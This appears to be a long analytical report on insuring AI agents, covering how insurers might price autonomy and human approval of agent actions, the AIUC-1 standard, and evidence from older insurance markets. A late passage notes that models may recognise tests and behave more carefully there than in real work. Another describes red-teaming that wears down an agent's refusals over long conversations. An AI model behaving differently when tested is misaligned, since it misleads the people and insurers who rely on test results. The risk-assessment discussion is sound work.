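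An insurer with no competitors can keep the savings from preventing losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research in which monopoly insurers invested more in prevention. It also warns that a monopoly could hold standards down where liability depends on negligence, because courts often compare a firm's conduct with normal practice in its industry. If no accounting firm required approval for an AI agent's deletions, a client would find it harder to prove that skipping approval was negligent, so the monopoly insurer would have a reason not to encourage firms to require it.

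### Insurance as permission to delegate

The sceptics' case so far is mostly that insurance would not change how firms behave, but some features of the market could lead firms to delegate more. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity that cannot be insured is effectively prohibited. If that is right, selling cover for AI agents would in effect permit those businesses to use them.

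In a hypothetical case, an airline's AI refund agent needs an employee's approval for anything above $1,000. The operations manager wants to remove the approvals, but the legal department objects because nobody can say how bad a mistake might be. The vendor then provides a safety certificate and an insurance policy with a $5 million limit. These can change the outcome even if neither mentions approvals, because they give the manager an outside assessment to cite if something goes wrong and the legal department a policy to rely on.

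The certificate may not justify that confidence, because the airline can give the agent permissions that no auditor tested. If the vendor bought the policy, the insurer may never have examined the airline. Many businesses use ElevenLabs' voice agents, for example, and each could take the vendor's insurance as a reason to give its own agent more authority.

Suppose the accounting firm is solvent, uninsured and paying for approvals, and its agent causes expected losses of $800 a year. If the firm buys a flat-priced policy and drops the approvals, expected losses rise to $8,000. The firm saves $5,000 in wages but creates $7,200 in extra losses, most of which fall on the insurer and, through premiums, on the insurer's other customers.

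Supporters can reply that more delegation is not harmful in itself, and that an insurer is doing its job when it gives firms the confidence to delegate. If approvals cost a firm $15,000 a year and prevent $7,200 in losses, they waste money. If the firm dropped them, an accurately priced policy would charge it for the added risk and compensate its clients.

That is a good reply for losses that lead to claims, but many won't. If only one affected client in five made a claim, the firm's yearly saving from approvals under accurate pricing would fall from $11,700 to $2,340. The firm would then drop approvals that cost $5,000, even though they still prevented $7,200 in losses. The insurer would have priced its own risk correctly, but clients who never claimed would have paid for most of the mistakes. This matters most for errors like the one Moffatt faced, where the loss is small and contesting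 it takes months.

Insurers could limit the effect by writing the agent's permissions into the certificate and the policy, so that both lapse if the deployer exceeds them. Then a manager who wanted to remove approvals would have to ask the insurer first.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how much autonomy firms gave AI agents before and after buying AI insurance. The argument therefore rests on incentives and on the expectation, which Trout and colleagues share, that insurance will ease executives' fear of AI errors.

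### Firms that never buy

Insurers have no influence over firms they don't insure, and overconfident firms are the least likely to buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that the developer racing hardest to build powerful agents is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risks.

The opposite pattern appears in natural disaster insurance, where people who buy more coverage also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more. If AI insurance attracts the same sort of customer, insured firms will have fewer accidents than uninsured ones even if insurers do nothing to prevent them. An insurer could then publish low accident rates that result more from its customers' caution than from its inspections.

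Contracts get some reluctant firms to buy insurance, as when a hospital requires its vendor to carry it. But these requirements protect only people with the bargaining power to demand them. Moffatt, for example, could not have made Air Canada insure its chatbot as a condition of buying a ticket.

Legally requiring everyone to buy insurance would not make insurers monitor risks closely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines a broad duty to insure that covers both developers and the firms that deploy their models, with moderate coverage limits and many permitted exclusions, and concludes that it would do little if anything to improve welfare. Insurers would spread their efforts over many small policies, and the largest companies could satisfy the law through their own captive insurers.

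### Evidence that would count against the sceptics

The most direct test would be for a broker to ask several insurers to quote for two accounting firms with the same revenue, clients, agent and claims history. An employee would approve every deletion at the first firm, and nobody would at the second. If insurers repeatedly quoted the first firm a lower premium, the sceptics would be wrong to claim that insurers ignore approvals. But the discount would have to be at least $4,550 to cover the firm's cost of approvals. A discount of $500 would show that insurers consider approvals, but it would be too small to give the firm a reason to keep them.

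A quote shows only what an insurer believes on the day of the application. The evidence would be stronger if insurers checked the logs during the year and raised the premium of a firm that had switched approvals off. Sceptics would also have to explain why insurers kept such conditions when prices were falling and rivals were offering cover without them.

The claim that insurance encourages delegation needs different evidence. Researchers could record what firms allow their agents to do before buying a policy and a year afterward, then compare the change with that at similar firms that applied at the same time but had to wait for cover. If the insured firms kept more approval steps, or removed them only where losses did not rise, that would count against the sceptics. Researchers would have to include losses suffered by customers who never made a claim.

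## Whether insurers can measure and price autonomy

Suppose an airline's AI agent handles 200,000 refund requests a year and makes 100 errors, of which 95 cost $200 each and five cost $10,000 each. An employee who approved every large refund could stop the five expensive errors. To reward the airline for these approvals, an insurer has to verify that they happen and estimate how much they save. The insurer can verify them if the airline cooperates, but the estimate is harder because insurers have few claims involving agents and the agents keep changing.

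### What an underwriter can see

The application form is the cheapest source of information for insurers. Besides questions about the agent, Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask who manages AI risk at the firm, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain the firm's main safeguards. They think these answers may be among the most useful an underwriter can get.

Applicants' answers can be unreliable, as their answers about multi-factor authentication showed. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance agency, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that cyber insurers didn't check the answers themselves until the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021 forced them to.

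Cyber insurers can do some of this checking by scanning a firm's systems from the internet, but such a scan reveals much less about an agent. It might show how easily a public chatbot can be made to follow hidden instructions, but not how much the chatbot can pay out or when an employee has to approve a payment. An insurer therefore needs access to the firm's internal records, and Proeve explains why both sides may resist. Customers fear that the insurer will use the records against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers may prefer not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it could face a claim.

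If the airline gives access, the insurer can check the permission settings to see what the agent could do on the day of the inspection, and the logs to see what it actually did. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often reviewers overrule the agent, which could reveal that reviewers are approving requests without checking them. Suppose the agent proposes 2,000 large refunds a year and about five are wrong, so a careful reviewer would reject about five. If the logs show no rejections all year, the reviewer probably isn't reading the requests, since an agent with this error rate has less than a 1 percent chance of going a year without a large mistake. The agent might also make fewer mistakes than expected. The insurer could find out which explanation is right by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue.

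Rejected refunds are also the best available evidence of how much money approvals save, and few insurance claims could provide evidence as direct. Each rejected refund is a loss that would have happened if nobody had checked, and the airline knows its exact size. A firm that records them can show its insurer, for example, that approvals stopped $50,000 of mistakes last year.

### AIUC-1

AIUC launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to collect much of this information in a single audit. According to Fortune, the standard combines requirements written for agents with existing material, including the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, and a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

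According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for an AIUC-1 support service, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society requirements concern the use of AI for cyberattacks or other catastrophic misuse, so they have little relevance to an airline that uses an agent to issue refunds.

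The security and reliability requirements are the most relevant to autonomy. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, lists access controls and the prevention of unauthorized agent actions under security, and four mandatory requirements under reliability. The agent's vendor must work to prevent hallucinations and restrict unsafe tool calls (a tool call is a command an agent uses to act on another system), and a third party must test for both problems. Safety is a larger area, with 12 requirements, including testing before deployment and flagging high-risk outputs. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists logging the agent's actions among the accountability controls.

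Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited as an auditor, says that an accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing the vendor's governance, policies and processes. These controls are reviewed once a year, while the technical tests are run at least every quarter. AIUC also updates the standard quarterly. CompliancePoint estimates that a firm that already manages its AI well may be able to get certified in five to ten weeks.

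Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and find that only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores in performance tests. For hallucinations, AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and the agent must pass a third-party evaluation. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations. AIUC employs Trout, so the comparison is not neutral.

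The certificate belongs to the agent's vendor, not to the airline that deploys the agent. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to certify and with which tools. He advises buyers to check which model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

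Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly, although other insurers carry the risk.

Even an honest AIUC-1 audit would not give an insurer enough information to price autonomy. The tests mainly check whether an agent stays within its limits, and reveal much less about whether those limits are sensible. An agent allowed to refund up to $10,000 could pass every test for unauthorized actions and still make the five expensive mistakes, because it had permission to make each payment. The hallucination tests might catch some of these errors. But the insurer could not learn from a pass how much money the airline's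 approvals save, or from the vendor's certificate whether the airline uses them.

### Armilla's assessments

Armilla assesses each system before insuring it, which is closer to what individual pricing requires. It includes a certification of the AI system and a risk report with each policy, and draws on more than 500 evaluations from regulated industries. Armilla's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* says its underwriting also uses its own databases of AI incidents, lawsuits and regulation, and information from the customer, such as audits, monitoring results and evidence of how mature the customer's governance is. Armilla's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* lists compliance with ISO 42001 as another input and describes turning measured risk into coverage terms and prices, but does not give the weight of any input.

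Reuters (2025) reported that Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said the company can "project out the probability of that model failing" without the years of claims data that insurers usually need. Suppose Armilla correctly predicts that the refund agent will make 100 errors. If each costs $200, the expected loss is $20,000. If five of them instead cost an average of $10,000, it is $69,000. The difference depends on what the agent has permission to do when it fails, so an insurer can't estimate it by assessing the model alone.

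### Autonomy in published prices

No insurer appears to have published a rating plan (the rules for calculating a customer's premium) that bases the premium on how much an agent may do without approval. No public application form seems to link this to a price either. In most of the market, according to Proeve, a technology company can buy an ordinary errors and omissions policy with an AI endorsement, and its premium will depend on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a firm selling payroll software. An airline priced this way would not lower its premium by having a person approve its agent's large refunds.

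Cowbell has come closest to measuring and pricing autonomy. In July 2026 it added three AI factors to its system for rating cyber risk, one of them named for autonomy. Its product page defines that factor as the authority AI systems have, including their ability to "operate without human approval". In its longer announcement, however, Cowbell bases the factor largely on how reliable a system is, using measures such as hallucination rates and resistance to manipulation. Human oversight, including whether someone can interrupt or reverse a decision, counts toward a different factor called observability. An insurer could therefore give an agent a better autonomy score because its model improved, even if the agent had just gained permission to spend more money.

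Cowbell plans to update the scores using software that collects data from customers' AI systems. Cowbell's *AI and Insurance* predicts that the company's new factors will redefine how AI risk is priced, but Cowbell has not published a discount or surcharge. It could use the scores only to decide which firms to insure.

Trout and colleagues recommend that industry bodies write standard application forms and a rating schedule for agents, which suggests that the market has neither. According to Snape (2026) in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, the broker Lockton has warned that transactions by autonomous agents could lead to different underwriting and pricing. This is a forecast, but some insurers may already charge for autonomy without disclosing it, since they have commercial reasons to keep their pricing methods secret.

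### What an approval step is worth

For the refund agent, much could depend on the method an insurer chooses. Without approvals, the expected loss is 95 × $200 plus 5 × $10,000, or $69,000 a year. With a reviewer who stops all five large errors, it is $19,000. If, for simplicity, the policy has no retention and covers every error, a 60 percent target loss ratio gives a premium of $115,000 without approvals and about $31,700 with them. Approvals would save the airline about $83,300 a year in premium, so it would keep a reviewer who costs $60,000 a year but not one who costs $150,000.

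This calculation assumes that the insurer's expenses and profit shrink in proportion to claims, but many expenses would not. The insurer still has to issue the policy, pay the broker and inspect the agent, and the inspection may cost more if the airline has approvals to check. At the 30 percent share used earlier, expenses are $34,500 of the $115,000 premium. If they stay at that level and profit remains 10 percent of the premium, the price with approvals is ($19,000 + $34,500) / 0.9, or about $59,400. The saving drops to $55,600, which is less than the reviewer's $60,000 cost, so the airline no longer keeps the reviewer.

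| How the insurer sets the price | Premium without approvals | Premium with approvals | Saving | Does the airline keep a $60,000 reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to expected claims | $115,000 | $31,700 | $83,300 | Yes |
| Expected claims plus fixed expenses | $115,000 | $59,400 | $55,600 | No |
| A 25 percent discount, as in cyber insurance | $115,000 | $86,250 | $28,750 | No |
| Revenue, headcount and industry only | $115,000 | $115,000 | $0 | No |

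Only the most generous pricing method would lead the airline to keep the reviewer, and it may be too generous. The reviewer costs $60,000 and prevents $50,000 of losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives the rule that oversight should prevent at least as much in claims as it costs. By that rule, the airline should let the reviewer go unless the errors also cause harm that nobody claims for. An insurer that priced strictly in proportion to claims would be rewarding the airline for giving its agent too little autonomy.

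Under proportional pricing, the reviewer also has to catch at least four of the five large errors to justify the $60,000 salary, because catching three would save only $50,000 in premium.

Checking fewer refunds could help. Checking all 2,000 large refunds costs $60,000, or $30 each, and prevents an average of $25 in losses per refund. If the airline could identify the riskier half and check only those, it would spend $30,000 and still catch most of the errors. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* tests a way to rank an agent's work by risk. The method scores each action in the logs on whether anyone can undo it, how much damage it could do, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent caused it. The irreversibility score multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero.

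On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning it would rank a bad run as riskier than a good one about 64 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent, and a neural network trained on the same logs reached 68 percent. The score is weak, but it might be enough to save money. If a score for refunds worked equally well and followed the usual bell curves, the riskier half would contain about 69 percent of the large errors, and the airline would spend $30,000 to prevent about $34,500 in losses.

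The same paper reports much stronger results for pricing, where its method cut the average error from $17,700 to $569 per task. The prices come from a simulated portfolio, and the researchers calculated the losses with their own rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by those rules, but nobody has yet tested the prices against claims that an insurer paid, because no such claims histories exist.

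### How many claims an insurer needs

Actuaries use credibility theory to decide how much weight a set of claims deserves. In its classical form, the actuary first chooses a standard for full credibility. A common one is that the estimated claim frequency should be within 5 percent of the true frequency with 90 percent confidence. If claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, the number needed is

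n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

The 1.645 is there because 90 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its average. The refund agent makes five large errors a year, so an insurer would need to watch about 216 similar agents for a year to see 1,082 large errors.

An insurer with fewer claims gives them partial weight and relies on its earlier estimate for the rest:

Z = √(claims observed / 1,082)

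new estimate = Z × observed frequency + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate

With 43 claims, Z, the weight given to observed claims, is about 0.2. Suppose an insurer first assumes that every refund agent makes five large errors a year. It then records 43 large errors at airlines that use approvals, an average of two a year per agent. Its new estimate for those airlines is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5, or 4.4 a year. At $10,000 an error and a 60 percent target loss ratio, the annual discount for approvals is $10,000 per agent. With enough claims to rely fully on the observed figure, the discount would be $50,000. An insurer with little data may therefore give a small discount for a safeguard that works well, even if it believes that supervision matters.

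The total cost of claims is harder to estimate than their frequency, because claims differ in size. The standard formula for the number of claims needed multiplies 1,082 by the average of the squared claim sizes divided by the square of the average claim. For the refund agent this ratio is about 10.6, mostly because of the five $10,000 errors, so the insurer needs about 11,450 claims, or 115 years of errors from one agent. If a reviewer stops the large errors, the remaining claims are all $200, and the insurer needs only 1,082 of them, which it could collect from 12 agents in a year. Approvals reduce losses and make the remaining ones easier to predict, which gives an insurer another reason to prefer customers that use them.

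These thresholds are conventions, and insurers often sell cover long before they meet them. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power, where insurers with very little data put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor each year. A later study found this to be within the right order of magnitude, while a government report from the same period had estimated 1 in 20,000. Expert judgment can therefore produce useful estimates from little data. But an airline couldn't use an estimate that is only within the right order of magnitude to decide whether to keep its reviewer, because it could not distinguish five large errors a year from fifteen.

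### Why old claims lose their value

Reactors also changed slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and about eight months for agents. They report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. By the time an insurer has a year of claims, its customers may be using agents that can handle tasks eight times as long.

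A model update can raise or lower the error rate for every customer at once. A new tool can lead to errors unlike any in past claims. If the refund agent is allowed to rebook flights, for instance, its refund history will be little help in estimating how often it strands passengers. If the airline raises the refund cap from $10,000 to $50,000, old claims will include no examples of the largest errors the agent can now make.

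Suppose an insurer collects 43 relevant claims between major model updates, and each update halves the value of all earlier claims. Its effective total is 43 + 21.5 + 10.75 and so on, which never exceeds 86. The weight it could give its own data would level off at 0.28, however long it stayed in business. Full credibility, a weight of 1, would take about 541 claims per update, so a large insurer or a shared database has a much better chance of getting there than a start-up.

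Permissions are an exception because an insurer can calculate part of their effect without any claims data. If the airline's payment system blocks refunds above $1,000, no single refund error can cost more than that, whichever model the agent uses. Limiting each of the five large errors to $1,000 reduces the expected loss from $69,000 to $24,000 and the premium under proportional pricing from $115,000 to $40,000. The airline would still need someone to handle customers who are owed more than $1,000. The insurer should also ask for a daily cap, because an agent might pay the same refund several times.

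### Tests in place of claims

Insurers that lack useful claims data can test the agent instead. Trout and colleagues suggest using the results temporarily in place of actuarial tables, because a test measures the customer's current agent. Testing also costs less than waiting for accidents, and an agent can process 10,000 practice refunds, which would be impractical for a human employee.

Even 10,000 practice refunds are too few to measure the rate of large errors precisely. If they resemble the airline's ordinary requests, the agent will make about five errors, and there is a 78 percent chance that none of them will be large. A test with no large errors would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to 3 per 10,000 requests. Over 200,000 requests a year, that would mean up to 60 large errors, costing $600,000.

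The insurer would do better to test only requests for large refunds. The agent gets about 1 in 400 of these wrong, so 10,000 tests would produce about 25 errors, enough to estimate the true rate to within about a third at 90 percent confidence. That is precise enough to justify a substantial discount for approvals. The estimate is reliable only if the test requests are as confusing as real ones.

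Published benchmarks are worse for this purpose, because they use fixed tasks unrelated to the customer's business. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose", as quoted by Proeve. Gallagher Re still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models under controlled conditions, according to Global Reinsurance. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports that the broker also worries about models that developers release only to selected users, because insurers can't examine them independently. This is a serious problem for anyone insuring those developers or users, but it matters less for an airline that uses a widely available model.

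Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, is better at finding the worst case. A tester might spend a week trying to persuade the refund agent to send the largest payment it can. Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations for this, because an agent's refusals often weaken by the tenth request. They also suggest feeding one agent's corrupted output to others to see whether the error spreads. These tests help an insurer set a limit, but they don't show how often losses will occur. If 1 attack in 100 succeeds, the insurer still has to guess how many attacks the airline will face.

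### What reliability evidence means for a yearly audit

AI incidents are increasing, but the rate per use appears to be falling. AIUC's analysis of public data, included in a 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, found that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about 4-fold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent. The data are noisy and mix many kinds of harm. If the trend is real, an insurer that priced agents in 2025 using 2023 incident rates would have overestimated how often incidents occur per use by about fivefold.

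The worst losses have since grown. Trout and colleagues contrast the Air Canada chatbot case with a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. False claims in Google's AI search results cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues also cite research finding that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their consistency and robustness. Firms may therefore give agents more valuable work before the agents are dependable enough to do it unsupervised.

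An annual audit can miss both changes. Its results are six months old on average and almost a year old just before renewal. Quarterly tests cut the average age to about six weeks. For an airline, an audit after every model update or change in permissions would make even more sense.

Advanced models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and more frequent testing does not solve this problem. If a model behaves more carefully in tests than at work, its test results will understate its error rate and the insurer will undercharge every quarter. The insurer should treat a good test result as the lower end of the likely error rate until it has compared the result with the agent's real work, for example by having someone recheck a random sample of last month's refunds. If the agent makes 1 error per 2,000 requests in tests and 4 per 2,000 in the sample, the insurer should base the premium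 on the sample. Hiding practice requests among real ones would also make them harder for a model to recognise than a separate test.

### Incident records and monitoring

Underwriters can learn how agents fail from public incident databases, but Trout and colleagues note that these rarely if ever include exact costs. Insurers can often estimate the cost from similar human mistakes. A wrong refund, for example, costs an airline the same whether an agent or an employee issued it. But the databases also lack a reliable count of how many agents did the same work without an incident, and nobody can calculate how often incidents occur without it.

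Continuous monitoring can show insurers how much a customer uses an agent. The companies that host the models already know how many requests each customer makes, so an insurer could charge by use, as some car insurers do with driving data. If an airline's agent goes from handling 200,000 requests to 400,000, its expected losses also double, although the airline's revenue may not change. Trout and colleagues report that usage typically jumps when a firm moves from a pilot project to full deployment, and a premium based on revenue would not reflect that increase.

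Monitoring is much better at detecting changes in an agent's settings than changes in its error rate. The refund agent makes about eight errors in a typical month, with a two-in-three chance that none is large. An insurer could need years of logs to detect that large errors had become 50 percent more common, but it would see on the first day that the agent had started to pay large refunds without approval. The insurer could write the premium for each setting into the policy and apply the higher one from that day. This seems the most practical way to price autonomy with the tools available now, provided customers agree to share their logs and the insurer's prices for each setting are roughly right.

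### Evidence that would settle the question

Insurers could show their prices are roughly right by publishing claims data broken down by what each agent was allowed to do. Showing that approvals matter would take fewer than 1,082 claims. Suppose approvals cut large errors by half, from 5 a year per agent to 2.5. Ten agents without approvals would make about 50 large errors in a year, and ten with approvals would make about 25. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1 percent of the time. An insurer with a few dozen similar customers could run this comparison now.

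Comparing groups with different approval settings would require the groups to be otherwise alike, so data from firms that changed their settings while keeping the same agent would be more convincing. The insurer should also count errors that cost less than the retention, or it will miss most small errors.

A rate filing that listed autonomy as a factor would show that an insurer charges for it. Licensed American insurers generally have to file their rates as well as their policy wording, but the specialists most likely to price autonomy may never have to. Armilla sells through Lloyd's, whose insurers mostly operate in the United States as surplus lines insurers and are largely exempt from filing. The airline would need a discount of at least 52 percent to cover a $60,000 reviewer.

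## Evidence from fuel tanks, cars, workplaces and operating theatres

Insurers have not yet published claims data on AI agents, so the best evidence comes from older risks with decades of records. Some studies linked insurance to far fewer accidents, while others linked it to more deaths. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much of the risk the insurer could see and charge for.

### Leaking fuel tanks in three states

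In the 1980s most American gas stations stored fuel underground in bare steel tanks, which corroded and leaked into groundwater. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Private insurance was expensive and hard to find, so many states set up funds to pay for cleanups. An owner typically paid $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and most of the funds' remaining money came from a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon.

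By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares Michigan with two states that kept their funds, Illinois and Indiana. The data cover about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003.

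Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's base premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10 to 20 percent. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums at present value and cost only about $3,000 more to buy. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums, compared with the roughly $2,700 the owner would gain by waiting, so the premium was large enough to change the decision.

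| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, because federal rules also required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

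Those totals may be too high. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so its leak rate had more room to fall. If the rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities. The actual rate was 27 percent lower than that. This is still a large effect, but it amounts to about 2,000 leaks prevented instead of 3,200.

About half of Michigan's improvement relative to Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. The number of tanks over 20 years old at these stations held steady in Michigan but rose by 31 percent in Illinois. The other half came from stations that closed. The two states closed about the same share of their stations, but the ones that closed in Michigan had leaked more. The AI equivalent of closing a station would be a firm taking its agent off a task because the insurance costs too much.

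The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its system, so anything else that happened in Michigan around 1995 could have contributed to the result. The records also lack installation dates for 53 percent of the tanks in Illinois, compared with 14 percent in Michigan. And private insurance gave owners a reason to hide leaks, since a reported leak raised the premium. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because an owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day and regulators checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. Yin and colleagues asked other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

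Every owner in the study had to be insured both before and after the change. The results therefore show that insurance priced by risk prevented more leaks than insurance at a flat price, but not that insured firms are more careful than uninsured ones. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers often only undo carelessness that insurance caused. They could accept all these figures and reply that Michigan's private insurers undid carelessness that the state fund had caused.

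*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) partly answers that objection. It argues that fines give small firms too little reason to prevent leaks, because a small firm can declare bankruptcy and avoid paying. Many gas stations could do this, as could the accounting firm with only $100,000 to lose, so a risk-based premium can make such firms more careful than they would be without insurance.

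The state funds also required owners to meet federal technical standards to qualify, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not necessarily withhold payment from those who fell short. Refusing to pay would have left the leaked fuel in the ground. An insurer that makes approvals a condition of cover could face a similar choice if refusing a claim meant that people harmed by an agent got nothing.

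### Drivers who accept a tracking device

Tank insurers could base their prices on a tank's age and construction. Car insurers usually can't see how their customers drive, so they rely on information such as the driver's age, vehicle and past accidents. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that let new customers volunteer for monitoring. These drivers plugged a device into their cars for up to six months. It recorded mileage, speeding, hard braking and night driving, and could beep when it detected something that would count against the driver.

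Volunteers got a small discount for joining. When they renewed, the insurer adjusted their premiums based on their monitoring scores, giving an average discount of about 7 percent.

The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during the monitoring period with the same driver's claims afterward. They subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers to remove trends that affected everyone. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and the fuel tank study used a version of it. Drivers had 23 percent fewer claims while the insurer monitored them, but the improvement ended when the monitoring stopped. The estimated reduction was 29.5 percent for a driver who kept the device plugged in for the full six months.

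Safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer for monitoring. In the first six months, safer driving under monitoring explained only 64 percent of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and the rest existed before monitoring began. If the same were true of AI insurance, an insurer that credited itself with the whole difference between its customers and other firms would overstate its effect by more than half.

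A discount of about 7 percent can produce such a large response because braking more gently takes a driver very little effort. An approval step costs a firm wages every year, and the accounting firm would need about 36 percent off its premium to pay for approvals, so a modest discount is unlikely to have the same effect on deployers. It might be enough to encourage cheap precautions, such as a cap on refunds or a separate password for backups.

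Most drivers did not want the device. Only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the programme, and 27 percent of those who started dropped out. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need $93 to compensate for being monitored. They warn that people who refused may be less able to change how they drive, so the effect on all drivers would probably be smaller. The study cannot separate the effect of the discount from that of drivers knowing they were being watched.

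The car insurer kept its monitoring scores to itself. Jin and Vasserman modelled the market and found that forcing the insurer to share the scores would leave drivers worse off, because the insurer would have less reason to pay people to accept monitoring. This result is relevant to the proposal that AI insurers should pool their data. Pooling claims data after a loss may not have the same drawback, but an insurer that pays to collect logs from its customers' agents will probably want to keep them from its rivals.

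### Compulsory insurance and traffic deaths

Both of those studies compare one kind of insurance with another. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied what happens when uninsured drivers get insurance. Most American states made car insurance compulsory after 1970, and the study covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998.

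Dangerous roads might lead more people to buy insurance, so comparing insurance rates with death rates would not settle the question. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used the new laws as what economists call an instrument, something that changes how many drivers have insurance but should not otherwise affect deaths. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 percent. Traffic deaths rose by about 2 percent for each percentage-point drop in that share.

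Together, these figures imply that a typical law raised deaths by about 5 percent. But when Cohen and Dehejia looked directly at deaths in states that passed the laws, they found no statistically significant change. Their basic estimate was a fall in deaths, while their estimate for the years close to the law's passage was a rise. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully and offset some of the harm. If so, the laws affected deaths in a second way, which violates an assumption of their method. They argue that this would make their main estimate too low. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the 2 percent figure suggests.

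They found a larger effect from no-fault laws, which limit drivers' right to sue each other after an accident. These laws raised deaths by about 6 percent, presumably because careless drivers had less to fear from a lawsuit. A later study, *On the Road Again*, found that death rates tended to be higher in states that raised the minimum amount of compulsory cover between 1982 and 2006. This is also consistent with insurance making drivers less careful, though states that raise their minimums may differ in other ways.

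Compulsory car insurance may still be a good policy because, as Cohen and Dehejia stress, it compensates victims who might otherwise get nothing. But the result is evidence against the hope that insurance by itself makes people careful.

Shavell's model can reconcile the two sets of car studies, because in it the effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the customer is. For most of the period that Cohen and Dehejia studied, no insurer could tell whether a customer braked hard or drove fast. The device let insurers see some of that behavior, and claims fell.

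### Workplace injuries

Workers' compensation requires employers to pay for an injured employee's treatment and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault. Employers usually buy insurance to cover this. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that without workers' compensation, the rate of fatal injuries would rise by more than 20 percent. They argue that higher benefits raise premiums for dangerous employers, and that the resulting incentive to improve safety outweighs any carelessness the insurance causes.

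Deaths are a good measure here because employers can rarely hide them. But every state already had workers' compensation by 1982, so the 20 percent figure extrapolates to a situation that the data do not contain. Workers' compensation also makes employers pay without proof of negligence, so part of the benefit may come from stricter liability, with insurance only passing on the cost.

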